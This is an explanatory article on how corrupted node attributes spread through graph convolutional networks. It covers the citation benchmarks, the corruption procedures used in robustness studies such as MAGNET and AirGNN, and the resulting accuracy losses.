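# Masking and repairing corrupted node attributes in graph neural networks

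## Node attributes, graph convolution and the citation benchmarks

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes as input a graph, which is a set of objects (nodes) and the links between them (edges). Each node usually has a description too. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, an edge joins two papers when one cites the other, and each paper's description records which words it contains. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) surveys uses including recommendation, fraud detection, drug discovery and traffic forecasting. In all of them, the output for a node depends on its neighbours' descriptions as well as its own.

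Because of that dependence, a false value at one node can affect the results at several. False values arise when, for example, users of a social network fake their profiles or instruments misread. One remedy is masking and repair, in which a program marks suspicious values, so that later steps can disregard them, and computes replacements from the rest of the graph. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Representation Learning for Local Corruption Recovery*, built a method of this type, named MAGNET after the mask, the optimisation algorithm (ADMM) and the graph that it combines.

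### Attributed graphs and node classification

Two matrices represent an attributed graph with n nodes and d features. In the n × n adjacency matrix A, the entry A_ij is 1 if an edge joins nodes i and j, and 0 otherwise. The n × d feature matrix X has a row for each node and a column for each feature. Each number X_ij in it is an attribute entry, the value of feature j at node i.

Node classification means predicting a class for every node when only a few nodes have labels. In the citation benchmarks, the class is a paper's research topic. The setting is usually transductive, meaning that the training graph already includes the nodes to classify, with their attributes and edges but not their labels.

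### One layer of a graph convolutional network

Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), the plain model against which Zhou and colleagues later measured their repairs. One layer computes

H′ = σ(ÂHW).

H holds the current representation of every node, one row each, and starts out as X. W is a matrix of learned weights that recombines the columns of H in the same way at every node. σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The graph enters only through Â, which is built after adding an edge from each node to itself. If d̃_u is the number of edges node u then has, the entry of Â for nodes u and v is 1/√(d̃_u d̃_v) when an edge joins them and 0 otherwise. Multiplying H by Â replaces each node's row with a weighted sum of that row and its neighbours'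 rows, a step called message passing.

In a chain of three papers, the only edges join paper 1 to paper 2 and paper 2 to paper 3. The degrees d̃, which include self-edges, are 2, 3 and 2, and Â is as follows.

| | Weight on paper 1 | Weight on paper 2 | Weight on paper 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New value at paper 1 | 0.500 | 0.408 | 0 |
| New value at paper 2 | 0.408 | 0.333 | 0.408 |
| New value at paper 3 | 0 | 0.408 | 0.500 |

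If a word occurs only in paper 1, its column in X is (1, 0, 0). Ignoring W and σ, one multiplication by Â gives (0.500, 0.408, 0), so paper 2 now has a substantial value for a word it does not contain. A second multiplication gives (0.417, 0.340, 0.167), so paper 3, two steps from paper 1, now has a nonzero value too. People often call this averaging, which is slightly loose because the weights in a row of Â need not add up to 1.

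Kipf and Welling's classifier stacks two such layers and ends with a softmax, a function that turns scores into class probabilities:

Z = softmax(Â ReLU(ÂXW⁽⁰⁾) W⁽¹⁾).

Training compares Z with the true classes at the labelled nodes only. The attributes of unlabelled nodes within two steps of a labelled one still enter the calculation, so they influence the weights. Kipf and Welling got their best results on the citation networks with two or three layers, and adding many more did not help.

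### Homophily, smoothness and graph frequency

Mixing a paper's words with its neighbours' words helps if the neighbours are about the same subject. Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to share labels and have similar attributes. Abbahaddou (2025), in *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, measures label homophily as the fraction of edges that join nodes with the same label. A value near 1 means strong homophily, and a value near 0 means heterophily. Bahi gives the example of a fraud network in which fraudulent accounts connect to legitimate ones for cover. Averaging over neighbours in such a network erases the signal that a classifier needs.

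The ratio ignores attributes. For those the usual measure is the smoothness energy, also known as Dirichlet energy,

tr(XᵀL̃X), with L̃ = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2).

Here I is the identity matrix, D is the diagonal matrix of node degrees (a node's degree d is its number of edges, not counting the self-edge), and L̃ is the normalised graph Laplacian. The trace, tr, adds up the energies of the separate features. The energy equals the sum of (X_uj/√d_u − X_vj/√d_v)² over every edge (u, v) and every feature j, so it grows when linked nodes have different values. In the three-paper chain, a word that all three papers contain has an energy of 0.17, while a word in only the two outer papers has an energy of 2.

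The same energy can be split by graph frequency. The eigenvectors uᵢ of L̃ are patterns of values over the nodes, and the eigenvalue λᵢ of each, between 0 and 2, is its frequency. Patterns with higher frequencies change more across edges. Any column x of X is a weighted sum of these patterns, and its energy is the sum of λᵢ(uᵢᵀx)², where uᵢᵀx is the amount of pattern i in the column. *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (2024) explains that a column with low energy therefore consists mostly of low-frequency patterns, which largely survive aggregation over neighbours.

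A low-pass filter keeps low frequencies and weakens high ones. NT and Maehara (2019), in *Revisiting Graph Neural Networks*, argued that GNNs only low-pass filter the attributes. *Position* (2026), a critique of frequency-based accounts of GNNs, accepts that GCNs favour low frequencies but rejects a common justification, which infers this from the order of the Laplacian's eigenvalues. Showing it requires calculating how strongly the propagation matrix scales each pattern. For the three-paper chain, Â multiplies its own smoothest pattern by 1, the intermediate pattern by 1/2 and the most abrupt one by −1/6, so the GCN does favour low frequencies there. It has no sharp cut-off, however, because abrupt content shrinks at each layer without disappearing.

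High-frequency attributes may still be correct, however. A word that occurs in one paper and in none of its neighbours changes abruptly across the graph, but it may be a genuine part of that paper.

### Cora, Citeseer and PubMed

The standard benchmarks are three citation networks: Cora, PubMed and Citeseer. Cora contains machine-learning papers. *Cora readme* (Grimal, 2012) lists seven classes: neural networks, rule learning, reinforcement learning, probabilistic methods, theory, genetic algorithms and case-based methods. PubMed contains papers on diabetes, and its classes, according to the research group LINQS, are experimental, type 1 and type 2 diabetes. Citeseer has six classes of documents.

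Yang, Cohen and Salakhutdinov (2016) introduced the division into training and test papers in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning with Graph Embeddings*. They treated every citation as an undirected edge and drew 20 papers per class at random to supply training labels and another 1,000 as the test set. Kipf and Welling kept the split and used a further 500 labelled papers to choose settings such as the number of hidden units.

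| | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers (nodes) | 2,708 | 3,327 | 19,717 |
| Citation links (edges) | 5,429 | 4,732 | 44,338 |
| Words (features) | 1,433 | 3,703 | 500 |
| Attribute entries in X | 3.9 million | 12.3 million | 9.9 million |
| Classes | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Training labels | 140 | 120 | 60 |
| Labelled share of all papers | 5.2% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| Attribute values | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | continuous |
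| Accuracy from words alone | 55.1% | 46.5% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy from links alone | 68.0% | 45.3% | 63.0% |
| Accuracy of a GCN | 81.5% | 70.3% | 79.0% |

In Cora and Citeseer, an attribute entry is 1 if the word occurs in the paper and 0 otherwise. PubMed uses TF/IDF weights, which rise with the frequency of a word in the paper and fall with the number of papers that contain it. The weights start at 0, and Zhou and colleagues give the maximum as 1.226 in one place and 1.263 in another. A corrupted entry in PubMed can therefore be off by any amount, rather than only flipped between 0 and 1 as in Cora and Citeseer.

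The accuracies in the table come from Kipf and Welling. For "words alone" they removed Â from the network, which leaves an ordinary neural network that classifies each paper in isolation. "Links alone" is label propagation, an older method that passes the known labels along the edges and ignores the words. NT and Maehara argue that the attributes in such benchmarks are already quite informative and that the graph only helps to remove noise from them. That fits PubMed, where the graph adds 7.6 percentage points to the accuracy of words alone. It fits Cora less well, because the graph adds 26.4 points there and links alone do better than words alone. This suggests that false words would do more harm on PubMed than on Cora, relative to how much the links can compensate.

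Papers in these networks have few neighbours, about four on average in Cora and fewer than three in Citeseer. This leaves few values from which to rebuild an entry using a paper's neighbours.

The benchmarks are also old, and Bahi reports that researchers now consider them too small to tell good models apart, because a simple model with careful tuning can match an elaborate one. When Kipf and Welling replaced the standard split with ten random ones, the GCN's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 67.9% on Citeseer and from 81.5% to 80.1% on Cora. A gap of one or two points between two defences on a single split is therefore weak evidence that either is better.

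### False attributes, false edges, false nodes and false labels

Attribute corruption, whether deliberate or accidental, makes some entries of X wrong but leaves the nodes, edges and labels unchanged. Much of the research on attacks instead concerns edges, which many researchers believe are the more vulnerable part of a graph. An edge attack adds or removes links, which changes A. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) uses one notation for both cases, in which an attacker turns (A, X) into (A′, X′) within a budget that limits the changes.

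Node injection adds nodes that the attacker controls and connects them to existing ones, so both A and X grow. *JANUS* (2025) presents such an attack and distinguishes it from attacks that change only the edges or features of existing nodes. Attribute injection, despite the similar name, gives an existing node false attributes and adds no nodes. Wrong labels can do harm even when A and X are both correct, because the training loss then pushes the weights towards wrong answers.

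A remedy for one of these problems may not fix another, because deleting a suspicious edge does not correct a false word in X, and rewriting X does not remove a false edge.

*A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) divides attacks, whether on features or on the graph, into poisoning and evasion according to when the corruption is present. In poisoning, it is present during training, so the model fits its weights to false data. In evasion, the model trains on clean data and the corruption appears only afterwards, in the input for prediction. In transductive learning, false words in a test paper count as poisoning if they are present while the model trains, even though training never uses the paper's label. Zhou and colleagues tested MAGNET under poisoning.

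### Small noise everywhere, large errors in a few places

Zhou and colleagues write the observed feature matrix as a sum of three matrices:

X = Ū + E₁ + E₂.

Ū is the clean signal, which nobody observes directly. E₁ is global noise, small errors that may affect every entry and average out to zero. E₂ holds the local corruptions. It is sparse, meaning nearly all its entries are zero, but the rest can be large. Where E₂ is zero, X should be close to Ū. If the true weight of a word in a PubMed paper is 0.05, noise might turn it into 0.06 and a local corruption into 0.9. MAGNET's repair step starts from this equation.

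The equation describes PubMed more literally than Cora. Cora's attribute matrix contains only zeros and ones, so a wrong entry is always off by 1. Small noise in every entry therefore has no direct counterpart in Cora, and E₂ has to represent all the errors.

The two error terms need different handling, as a simple example shows. Suppose every node has three neighbours, their clean values are nearly equal, and smoothing replaces each value with the plain average of the node's own value and its neighbours'. If every value carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of only 0.05, because positive and negative errors partly cancel. If instead one entry is wrong by 1 and all the others are right, there is no opposite error to cancel it. After smoothing, that node is still off by 0.25, and so is each of its three neighbours, which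 had been correct. Repeated smoothing spreads the error more thinly over more nodes, but it also blurs the real differences between papers that classification depends on.

When errors are sparse, it makes more sense to identify the bad entries, re-estimate them from the trusted ones and keep the rest close to their observed values. This would not work against global noise, because every entry would be slightly wrong. The mask would have to flag the whole matrix, leaving no trusted values from which to re-estimate it.

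Selecting the bad entries requires knowing where they are, but only X is available. A 1 in X can come from a rare but genuine word or from a false one, and the equation does not determine whether it belongs to Ū or to E₂.

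## How attributes are corrupted in experiments

Citation benchmarks have no labels showing which entries are wrong. To test a repair, experimenters therefore treat the published X as the clean signal Ū, corrupt some entries themselves, and keep the original for comparison. The entries where the two matrices differ form the true mask, which they can use to check a detector. Any errors already in Cora or PubMed count as correct under this method.

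Experimenters commonly corrupt a node's attributes by copying in another node's attributes, inserting random Gaussian numbers, or using a model's gradients to choose harmful edits.

### Attribute injection

Zhou and colleagues adapted their main corruption from research on anomaly detection, where Kaize Ding and colleagues used a similar procedure in 2019. It has four steps:

1. Pick a target node i at random.
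2. Draw k other nodes at random from the graph.
3. Among these candidates, find the node j whose attributes are farthest from the target's, meaning that the Euclidean distance ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖₂ between rows i and j of X is largest.
4. Overwrite xᵢ with xⱼ.

The number of candidates, k, is 100 for Cora and Citeseer and 500 for PubMed. A larger k makes the replacement more extreme. With k = 1, the target would receive the words of a random paper. With k = 100, the donor ranks, on average, among the farthest 1% of all papers, and with k = 500, among the farthest 0.2%.

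Zhou and colleagues call this "swapping" attributes, but they describe copying one paper's row over another's while the donor keeps its own. A real swap would corrupt two papers and leave the number of papers containing each word unchanged. A copy corrupts one paper, removes its words from the data and leaves two papers with identical rows.

The attacker needs to know only X, not the labels, edges or classifier. The procedure does not check the donor's class, so the donor can be a paper on the same topic as the target, although a large distance between them makes this less likely. Before training, the donor's words replace the target's, while the target keeps its own citations.

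### A copied paper in Cora

A Cora paper contains on average about 18 of the 1,433 words. Suppose the target and the donor each contain 18 and have none in common. Copying the donor's row to the target then makes 36 entries wrong, 18 of them false 0s and 18 false 1s. The other 1,397 entries, all 0s, are still correct, so a mask that flagged the whole row would discard far more correct values than wrong ones.

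An even split is not typical, however, because Euclidean distance favours long documents. For rows of zeros and ones, the squared distance is simply the number of entries that differ:

‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² = nᵢ + nⱼ − 2c,

where nᵢ and nⱼ are the numbers of words in the two papers and c is the number they share. Three possible donors for a target with 18 words show the effect.

| Candidate | Words it contains | Words shared with the target | Squared distance |
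|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 28 |
| B | 18 | 0 | 36 |
| C | 30 | 4 | 40 |

The procedure picks C, the only candidate that shares any words with the target. Copying C produces 26 false ones and 14 false zeros. Cosine distance, which corrects for length, would rank A and B joint first. Since most pairs of papers share few words, length largely determines which of 100 candidates is chosen, and the corrupted papers end up with more words than average. A detector could therefore do slightly better just by counting words.

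In PubMed, a few words with high TF/IDF weights can dominate the distance while many other entries change only slightly, so it is less obvious which entries are corrupted. When Zhou and colleagues plotted the true mask, they counted any difference as a corruption in Cora and Citeseer, but only differences above 0.005 in PubMed.

### The missing number of corrupted nodes

Zhou and colleagues write that they corrupted "a certain number" of nodes, but neither their paper nor the instructions published with their code give the number. The instructions only name the folder that holds the two types of noise. Without the number, readers cannot directly compare the severity of this test with that of a study that corrupts, for instance, 10% of nodes.

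The assumption that E₂ is sparse does little to narrow down how many papers received a copied row. If 10% of Cora's papers received one, and each copy changed 36 entries, about 9,800 entries would be wrong, or 0.25% of the matrix. If every paper received one, the share would still be only 2.5%, even though every paper would have some wrong words.

### Random Gaussian attributes

Gaussian corruption requires no knowledge of the data beyond the size of X. In *Graph Neural Networks with Adaptive Residual*, Liu, Ding and colleagues replaced all the attributes of randomly chosen nodes with independent draws from a standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). They did this to 10% of nodes in a preliminary study and to between 1% and 30% in the main tests of their model, AirGNN.

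Liu and colleagues mainly tested evasion, training each model and choosing its settings on clean data before corrupting some of the test nodes. They averaged the results over ten random choices of nodes, because some nodes are more vulnerable than others, and reported accuracy separately for noisy and normal nodes. The MAGNET experiments report a single test accuracy for both groups combined, so readers cannot tell whether a method rescues the corrupted nodes or only protects the others.

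Gaussian replacement changes Cora's zeros and ones much more than a copied row does. All 1,433 entries in the row become wrong, and the expected squared distance from the original is 1,433 + 18 = 1,451, about 40 times the 36 in the earlier example. The corruption is also much easier to spot, because about half of the new values are negative and practically none is exactly 0 or 1. A check for impossible values would find every corrupted row, so a good result on this test is weak evidence that a method can find false words that look like ordinary ones.

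In *Adversarial Contrastive Graph Masked AutoEncoder Against Graph Structure and Feature Dual Attacks*, Shen, Shen and Pan (2025) added standard Gaussian noise to the existing attributes instead of replacing them. They trained their model, ACGMAE, on the corrupted graph, so this was poisoning. In some tests they also corrupted the edges. They set the feature perturbation rate at 50% but did not say what it is a percentage of. If it means half the nodes, or half the entries in each row, about half of X changes. Errors on that scale are not sparse, and they do not fit the description of small global noise either.

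Adding noise preserves some of the original information in a row, unlike replacement, which removes all of it from the row. The noisy values centre on 1 for words that are present and on 0 for words that are absent, but a single entry provides little information. An observed value of 1.2 is about twice as likely if the word is present as if it is absent. Because only about 1.3% of Cora's entries are ones, however, that value raises the chance that the word is present to only about 2.5%. A classifier therefore has to combine many such weak clues from the whole row and from neighbouring papers.

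### Edits guided by gradients

The third kind of corruption chooses its changes for the harm they do. The attacker first trains a surrogate, a stand-in for the model under attack, and then computes the gradient gᵢⱼ of a loss with respect to each attribute entry. This loss measures how badly the surrogate classifies, and gᵢⱼ estimates how much it would rise if Xᵢⱼ increased slightly. For binary attributes the only possible edit is a flip, and its estimated effect is

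(1 − 2Xᵢⱼ) gᵢⱼ.

The factor in brackets is 1 when the flip adds a word and −1 when it deletes one. In a simple version, the attacker makes the flip with the largest effect, recalculates the gradients and repeats until the budget runs out.

In the three-paper chain, after two rounds of message passing without W and σ, the value at paper 1 is a weighted sum of the original values at papers 1, 2 and 3, with weights 0.417, 0.340 and 0.167. Suppose each unit of a certain word raises a wrong class's score by 2 relative to the right one. Adding one unit of the word to paper 1 shifts paper 1's scores towards the wrong class by 0.83, while adding it to paper 2 or paper 3 instead shifts them by 0.68 or 0.33. An attacker who cannot edit a paper can therefore still shift its scores considerably by editing a neighbour.

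Nettack and Metattack are the best-known attacks of this general type. According to Shen and colleagues, Nettack targets the predictions for specific nodes, while Metattack targets a model's overall performance. Both can change edges as well as features, but experimenters can restrict them to editing only the feature matrix X.

Liu and colleagues used Nettack in this restricted form, with the implementation from DeepRobust, a library of attacks and defences. They chose 40 test nodes at random as targets and allowed changes to up to 80 feature dimensions. For a Cora paper with 18 words, 80 flips could delete every word and add 62 false ones, which is more than twice as many changes as a copied row causes. The smaller budgets, such as 5 or 10 changes, leave most of the paper's words in place.

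Metattack is designed for poisoning. The attacker looks for a corrupted matrix X′ that solves

max L_attack(θ\*(X′), X′), where θ\*(X′) = argmin L_train(θ, X′).

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and θ\*(X′) are the weights that training on X′ produces. The gradient of L_attack with respect to X′, called the meta-gradient, combines each entry's direct effect on the predictions, with the weights fixed, and its indirect effect through training. To compute the indirect effect, the attacker differentiates through the training procedure. Computing the meta-gradient requires more knowledge than copying a row, because the attacker needs the edges and the training labels to train the surrogate.

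Zhou and colleagues also used the DeepRobust implementation. They varied the amount of perturbation from graph to graph "to obtain a noticeable attack effect", so the attacks on Cora and PubMed did not have equal budgets. They left out two larger datasets, Wiki-CS and Coauthor-CS, on which the attack had no significant effect. The edits fell mostly on a minority of nodes, so a plot of the true mask would have shown little more than a few horizontal lines.

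### One surrogate and one corrupted matrix

For Metattack, Zhou and colleagues always used a two-layer GCN as the surrogate and gave every method they compared the same corrupted X. They call their corruptions black-box, which here means the attacker does not use the model under test.

Testing every defence on the same corrupted attribute matrix makes the comparison easier to interpret. If each defence faced an attack made for it, a difference in accuracy could come from the defence or from how well its attack had worked. The methods also share a single true mask.

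The disadvantage is that the attack works better against some models than others. The plain baseline has the same two-layer GCN architecture as the surrogate used to compute the edits. A method with a different architecture may do better partly because the edits transfer to it less well, even if it is no better at handling false attributes. This could inflate the results of APPNP and ElasticGNN, two methods in the comparison that are not plain GCNs. MAGNET has less of this advantage at its final step, which passes the repaired attributes to a two-layer GCN, but the surrogate did not include its repair step. Attribute injection avoids the problem because it uses no surrogate.

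The Metattack results use a fixed surrogate, so they measure resistance to an attack on GCNs in general. An attacker who knew that MAGNET used an autoencoder would be a harder test, because they could include it in the surrogate and look for false entries that the autoencoder reproduces well.

### Resemblance to errors in real data

| Corruption | What the attacker uses | Entries changed in one Cora row | When |
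|---|---|---|---|
| Copied row (Zhou and colleagues) | Attributes | About 36, if both papers have 18 words | Before training |
| Gaussian replacement (Liu and colleagues) | Nothing | All 1,433 | After training, in the main tests |
| Gaussian addition (Shen and colleagues) | Nothing | Up to 1,433 | Before training |
| Nettack on features (Liu and colleagues) | Attributes, edges, labels, surrogate | Up to 80 | After training |
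| Metattack on features (Zhou and colleagues) | Attributes, edges, labels, surrogate | Many in a few rows, few or none elsewhere | Before training |

A copied row resembles a record filed under the wrong name or a social-media profile taken from another user. It is also similar to the mismatched personal details that, as Zhou and colleagues mention, some people submit to protect their privacy. In all these cases each value is plausible, and the record looks normal until one compares it with its neighbours. But in real mix-ups nobody selects the most different of 100 records, and a careful impostor would choose a profile that fits in. Injection also provides little evidence about records with one or two wrong values.

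Gaussian noise is more realistic for measurements than for words. A faulty sensor can produce readings unrelated to the true ones, but a paper cannot contain a word a negative or fractional number of times. Liu and colleagues give the example of transport networks, where observations of traffic are uncertain. They also mention new users who have not completed their profiles. Neither Gaussian noise nor a copied row reproduces that situation, because the values are missing and the gaps are usually visible.

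Gradient-guided edits simulate a deliberate, well-informed attacker. Shen and colleagues describe attackers of this kind, who alter transaction histories and credit scores to mislead a fraud detector. Few real attackers could change any entry they liked, though. A fraudster can alter some parts of an account easily and others hardly at all, but a budget that only counts flips treats every change as equally difficult. Accidental errors don't follow a gradient, so these attacks are a poor guide to how much harm ordinary mistakes do.

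Injection and Gaussian noise also corrupt randomly chosen nodes, which spreads the errors across the graph. If 10% of nodes are corrupt and a node has four neighbours, all four are clean about 66% of the time and all four are corrupt only once in 10,000 cases. Real errors can cluster, as when fake accounts controlled by one person link mainly to each other. The neighbours that a repair would rely on are then false as well.

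## How corrupted attributes spread and what they cost

False attributes enter a GCN at particular nodes, and message passing then carries part of the error to others. A simplified network shows how much each node receives. Without the nonlinear function σ between layers, a GCN with L layers is just a product of matrices:

Z = Â^L X W.

Z now holds the class scores before the softmax, and W is the product of all the layers' weight matrices. Adding an error ΔX to the attributes changes the scores by exactly

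ΔZ = Â^L ΔX W.

If only node i is corrupt, and its row is wrong by δ, the scores of node u change by (Â^L)_ui δW. The first factor, (Â^L)_ui, is the influence of node i on node u, which depends only on the graph and is the same for every feature. The second, δW, is how much the false words would change a paper's scores if there were no edges. A false word at any node therefore does little harm if the classifier gives that word little weight.

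Restoring σ makes the formula approximate. ReLU can block part of an error by setting some hidden values to zero, but it cannot make the error spread further. With or without σ, a corrupted attribute row has no effect on nodes more than L steps away when the weights stay fixed.

### One false paper and its neighbours

Suppose every paper has four neighbours, about the average in Cora, and the graph has no short loops. Then each d̃ is 5, and every nonzero entry of Â is 0.2. The table shows how much one false paper influences itself and the papers around it.

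| Steps from the false paper | Papers at that distance | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the paper itself) | 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.104 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.200 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 12 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.024 |
| 3 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0.008 |

One layer removes 80% of the error from the false paper. A second layer removes no more, because the neighbours send back part of what they received. Over the two rounds, 0.04 of the error stays in place and each of the four neighbours returns another 0.04, which leaves the false paper with the same 20%. Message passing in this graph spreads the error out but doesn't reduce the total, since multiplying each influence by the number of papers at that distance gives a total of 1 in every column.

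In real citation networks the number of neighbours varies, which changes the total error. For example, in a small graph, one central paper has four neighbours, which have no other links. If the central paper's words are false, two layers leave 0.44 of the error there and pass 0.22 to each neighbour, a total of 1.33. If an outer paper's words are false, 0.35 of the error stays there, 0.22 reaches the centre and 0.10 reaches each of the other three, a total of 0.87. False words in a well-connected paper therefore do more damage overall, even though that paper has more neighbours to correct it.

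### When neighbours help and when they harm

Message passing can both raise and lower accuracy. When a paper's attributes are corrupted, neighbours with correct attributes dilute the error, which may be enough to restore the right class. But those neighbours also receive some of the error, and a paper with several corrupted neighbours may be misclassified even though its own words are correct.

The classifier's accuracy depends on how many papers have false words. In the four-neighbour graph, suppose that a paper's genuine words give its true class a lead of 1 over a rival class, and that false words reduce this lead by 4, to −3. After two layers, a paper's lead is 1 minus 4 times the combined influence of all the papers with false words within two steps, including itself if its words are false. If a paper has false words but no other paper within two steps does, its lead is 1 − 4 × 0.2 =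 0.2, so the classifier gets it right. If one neighbour also has false words, the lead falls to −0.12 and the classifier gets it wrong. A paper with genuine words keeps a lead of 0.04 when three neighbours have false words, but a fourth reduces the lead to −0.28.

If the false papers are scattered at random, the binomial distribution gives the expected error rates:

| Share of papers with false words | 10% | 20% | 30% |
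|---|---|---|---|
| All papers misclassified, no message passing | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| All papers misclassified, two layers | 6.5% | 28% | 58% |
| False papers misclassified, two layers | 57% | 89% | 98% |
| Correct papers misclassified, two layers | 0.9% | 12% | 40% |

At 10% corruption, message passing corrects more papers than it harms. At 20% it does more harm than good, and at 30% it nearly doubles the number of errors. The exact turning point matters little because the example assumes that all false words push towards the same wrong class with equal force. In practice they push towards different classes and partly cancel out, so a real network should tolerate more of them. The example also shows that the same overall accuracy can result from corrupted papers staying wrong or from correct papers becoming wrong.

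The example also assumes that neighbours belong to the same class. *How Do Probabilistic Graphical Models and Graph Neural Networks Look at Network Data?* (Lapenna and De Bacco, 2025) reports that 81% of edges in Cora and 74% in Citeseer join papers with the same label. In Wisconsin and Texas, two networks of university web pages, only 21% and 11% of edges join pages of the same class. In these two networks, dilution often replaces a page's false words with genuine words from pages of other classes, which may be no more helpful.

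### Errors in the learned weights

So far W has stayed the same, which is true of evasion. In poisoning, the model trains on the false attributes and learns different weights W′. The change in the scores then has two parts:

ΔZ = Â^L ΔX W′ + Â^L X (W′ − W).

The left-hand part can affect only nodes within L steps of a false row, but the right-hand part can affect any paper in the graph because all nodes share the same weights.

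Corrupted attributes do more harm when the training set is small. If 10% of Cora's papers, chosen at random, had false words, about two of the 20 labelled papers in each class would be affected, and several more would have an affected neighbour. A word common in the papers that supplied the false words could then look like evidence for the wrong topic.

### Depth and residual connections

Liu and colleagues studied the two effects separately in a preliminary study in 2021, before they designed AirGNN. They gave 10% of nodes Gaussian attributes and measured accuracy on these abnormal nodes and on the normal ones as they added layers, up to about 16. They tested the GCN, APPNP and GCNII. APPNP first applies an ordinary neural network to each node's own attributes and then spreads the results over the graph. GCNII is a variant of the GCN designed for many layers. They ran each model with and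 without a residual connection, which adds a node's original input back in after message passing.

| | Without residual connections | With residual connections |
|---|---|---|
| Normal nodes | Accuracy falls beyond about 2 layers (GCN, GCNII) or 10 (APPNP) | Accuracy keeps rising with depth, except in the GCN |
| Abnormal nodes | Accuracy rises considerably, then falls | Accuracy rises slightly, then falls |

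These patterns come from Cora, and Liu and colleagues report similar ones for Citeseer and PubMed. They attribute the GCN's exception to an unsuitable form of residual connection. Even at the best depth, the models still misclassified many abnormal nodes. In the published plots for these nodes, the accuracy axis extends to 70% for APPNP, but only to 40% for the GCN and 35% for GCNII.

The APPNP results give the clearest evidence about message passing because Liu and colleagues kept that model's neural network at two layers and added only rounds of propagation. Each extra layer of a GCN or GCNII also adds a weight matrix, so some of their decline at greater depth may occur because deeper models are harder to train.

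Smoothing accounts for the results without residual connections. Multiplying X by Â is one step of gradient descent, with step size 1, on half the smoothness energy, here calculated with self-edges:

½ tr(Xᵀ(I − Â)X).

Random attributes usually differ sharply from those of the neighbours, so the early steps remove much of the corruption. Further steps also remove the differences between papers with correct attributes. If the process continued forever on a connected graph, each paper's row would depend only on its number of neighbours and would contain no information about its topic.

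APPNP's residual connection prevents this. Each round computes

X_(k+1) = (1 − α) ÂX_k + αX_in,

where X_in is the input to message passing and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of it to add back. These steps minimise a different quantity,

α/(2(1 − α)) ‖X − X_in‖² + ½ tr(Xᵀ(I − Â)X).

The added term penalises any change to the input attributes, so the result is a compromise between smooth attributes and the original ones. More rounds bring the result closer to that compromise, which is why depth no longer hurts normal nodes.

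The penalty applies equally to false input. In the four-neighbour graph, ten rounds without a residual connection leave 1.7% of a false attribute at its own node. With a residual connection and α = 0.1, about 16% remains, and extra rounds hardly lower it. The same percentages apply to a genuine word that occurs in one paper and in none of its neighbours, so a single value of α cannot keep the genuine word and discard the false one. Liu and colleagues therefore gave AirGNN a residual weight that varies from node to node.

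### What a plain GCN lost on the citation networks

Zhou and colleagues measured how much accuracy an undefended two-layer GCN lost under poisoning. The accuracies are averages over ten repetitions, and the losses are in percentage points.

| | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean attributes | 81.26% | 71.77% | 79.01% |
| Attribute injection | 69.06% | 57.58% | 67.69% |
| Loss from injection | 12.20 | 14.19 | 11.32 |
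| Metattack | 75.07% | 55.32% | 72.88% |
| Loss from Metattack | 6.19 | 16.45 | 6.13 |

Variation between repetitions cannot explain these losses. The standard deviation was below one point everywhere except for Citeseer under Metattack, where it was 2.2.

Kipf and Welling tested label propagation, which uses only the links. On Cora, the GCN scores 13.3 points higher than that baseline with clean words but only 1.1 points higher after injection, so the false rows cancelled nearly all the benefit of having attributes. The advantage fell from 26.5 points to 12.3 on Citeseer and from 16.0 to 4.7 on PubMed. These differences are approximate because the GCN and label propagation results come from separate experiments.

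False attributes harmed PubMed slightly less than Cora, although PubMed's links add less to its words, which suggested it would be harmed more. This doesn't settle whether less informative links make a network more vulnerable, because the number of corrupted papers in each network is unknown. Citeseer's larger losses may therefore reflect more corruption, fewer links per paper, or both. Metattack's edits did less harm than copied rows on Cora and PubMed, but the budgets differed there too, so this isn't evidence that gradient-based attacks are weak.

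Zhou and colleagues also applied injection to five other graphs:

| | Clean GCN | GCN after injection | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-CS (Wikipedia articles) | 77.62% | 65.44% | 12.18 |
| Wisconsin (web pages) | 56.47% | 48.24% | 8.23 |
| Coauthor-CS (researchers) | 90.19% | 82.41% | 7.78 |
| Texas (web pages) | 65.14% | 58.92% | 6.22 |
| OGB-arxiv (papers) | 71.10% | 68.42% | 2.68 |

Wiki-CS has about 37 neighbours per node, which should dilute corruption strongly, but its loss was about the same as Cora's, so having many neighbours evidently does not guarantee protection. OGB-arxiv lost the least. It has by far the most training labels, 90,941 compared with Cora's 140, which would make the learned weights harder to distort. Its GCN also had three layers instead of two, so labels may not be the only reason. The results for the Wisconsin and Texas web-page networks are less certain because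 their test sets are tiny. The loss is equivalent to about four pages in Wisconsin and two in Texas.

### Real attributes in the wrong place

Assigning real attributes to the wrong nodes may reduce a model's accuracy more than replacing them with noise. In *Adaptive Node Feature Selection for Graph Neural Networks*, Navarro, Azizpour and Segarra (2026) trained GCNs after replacing every node's attributes. On PubMed, accuracy was 88.85% with the correct attributes, 76.23% with Gaussian noise, and 47.42% with the real attributes shuffled among the nodes, which is not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three classes. An ordinary neural network given the correct attributes but no links reached 88.65%. Shuffling also reduced accuracy more than noise did on the other seven graphs they tested.

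They explain the difference with an upper limit on the error in a GCN's output. Part of this limit grows with the distance between the attributes of papers in the same class, unless the links between those papers compensate. Shuffling gives papers in the same class attribute rows typical of different classes, which increases those distances.

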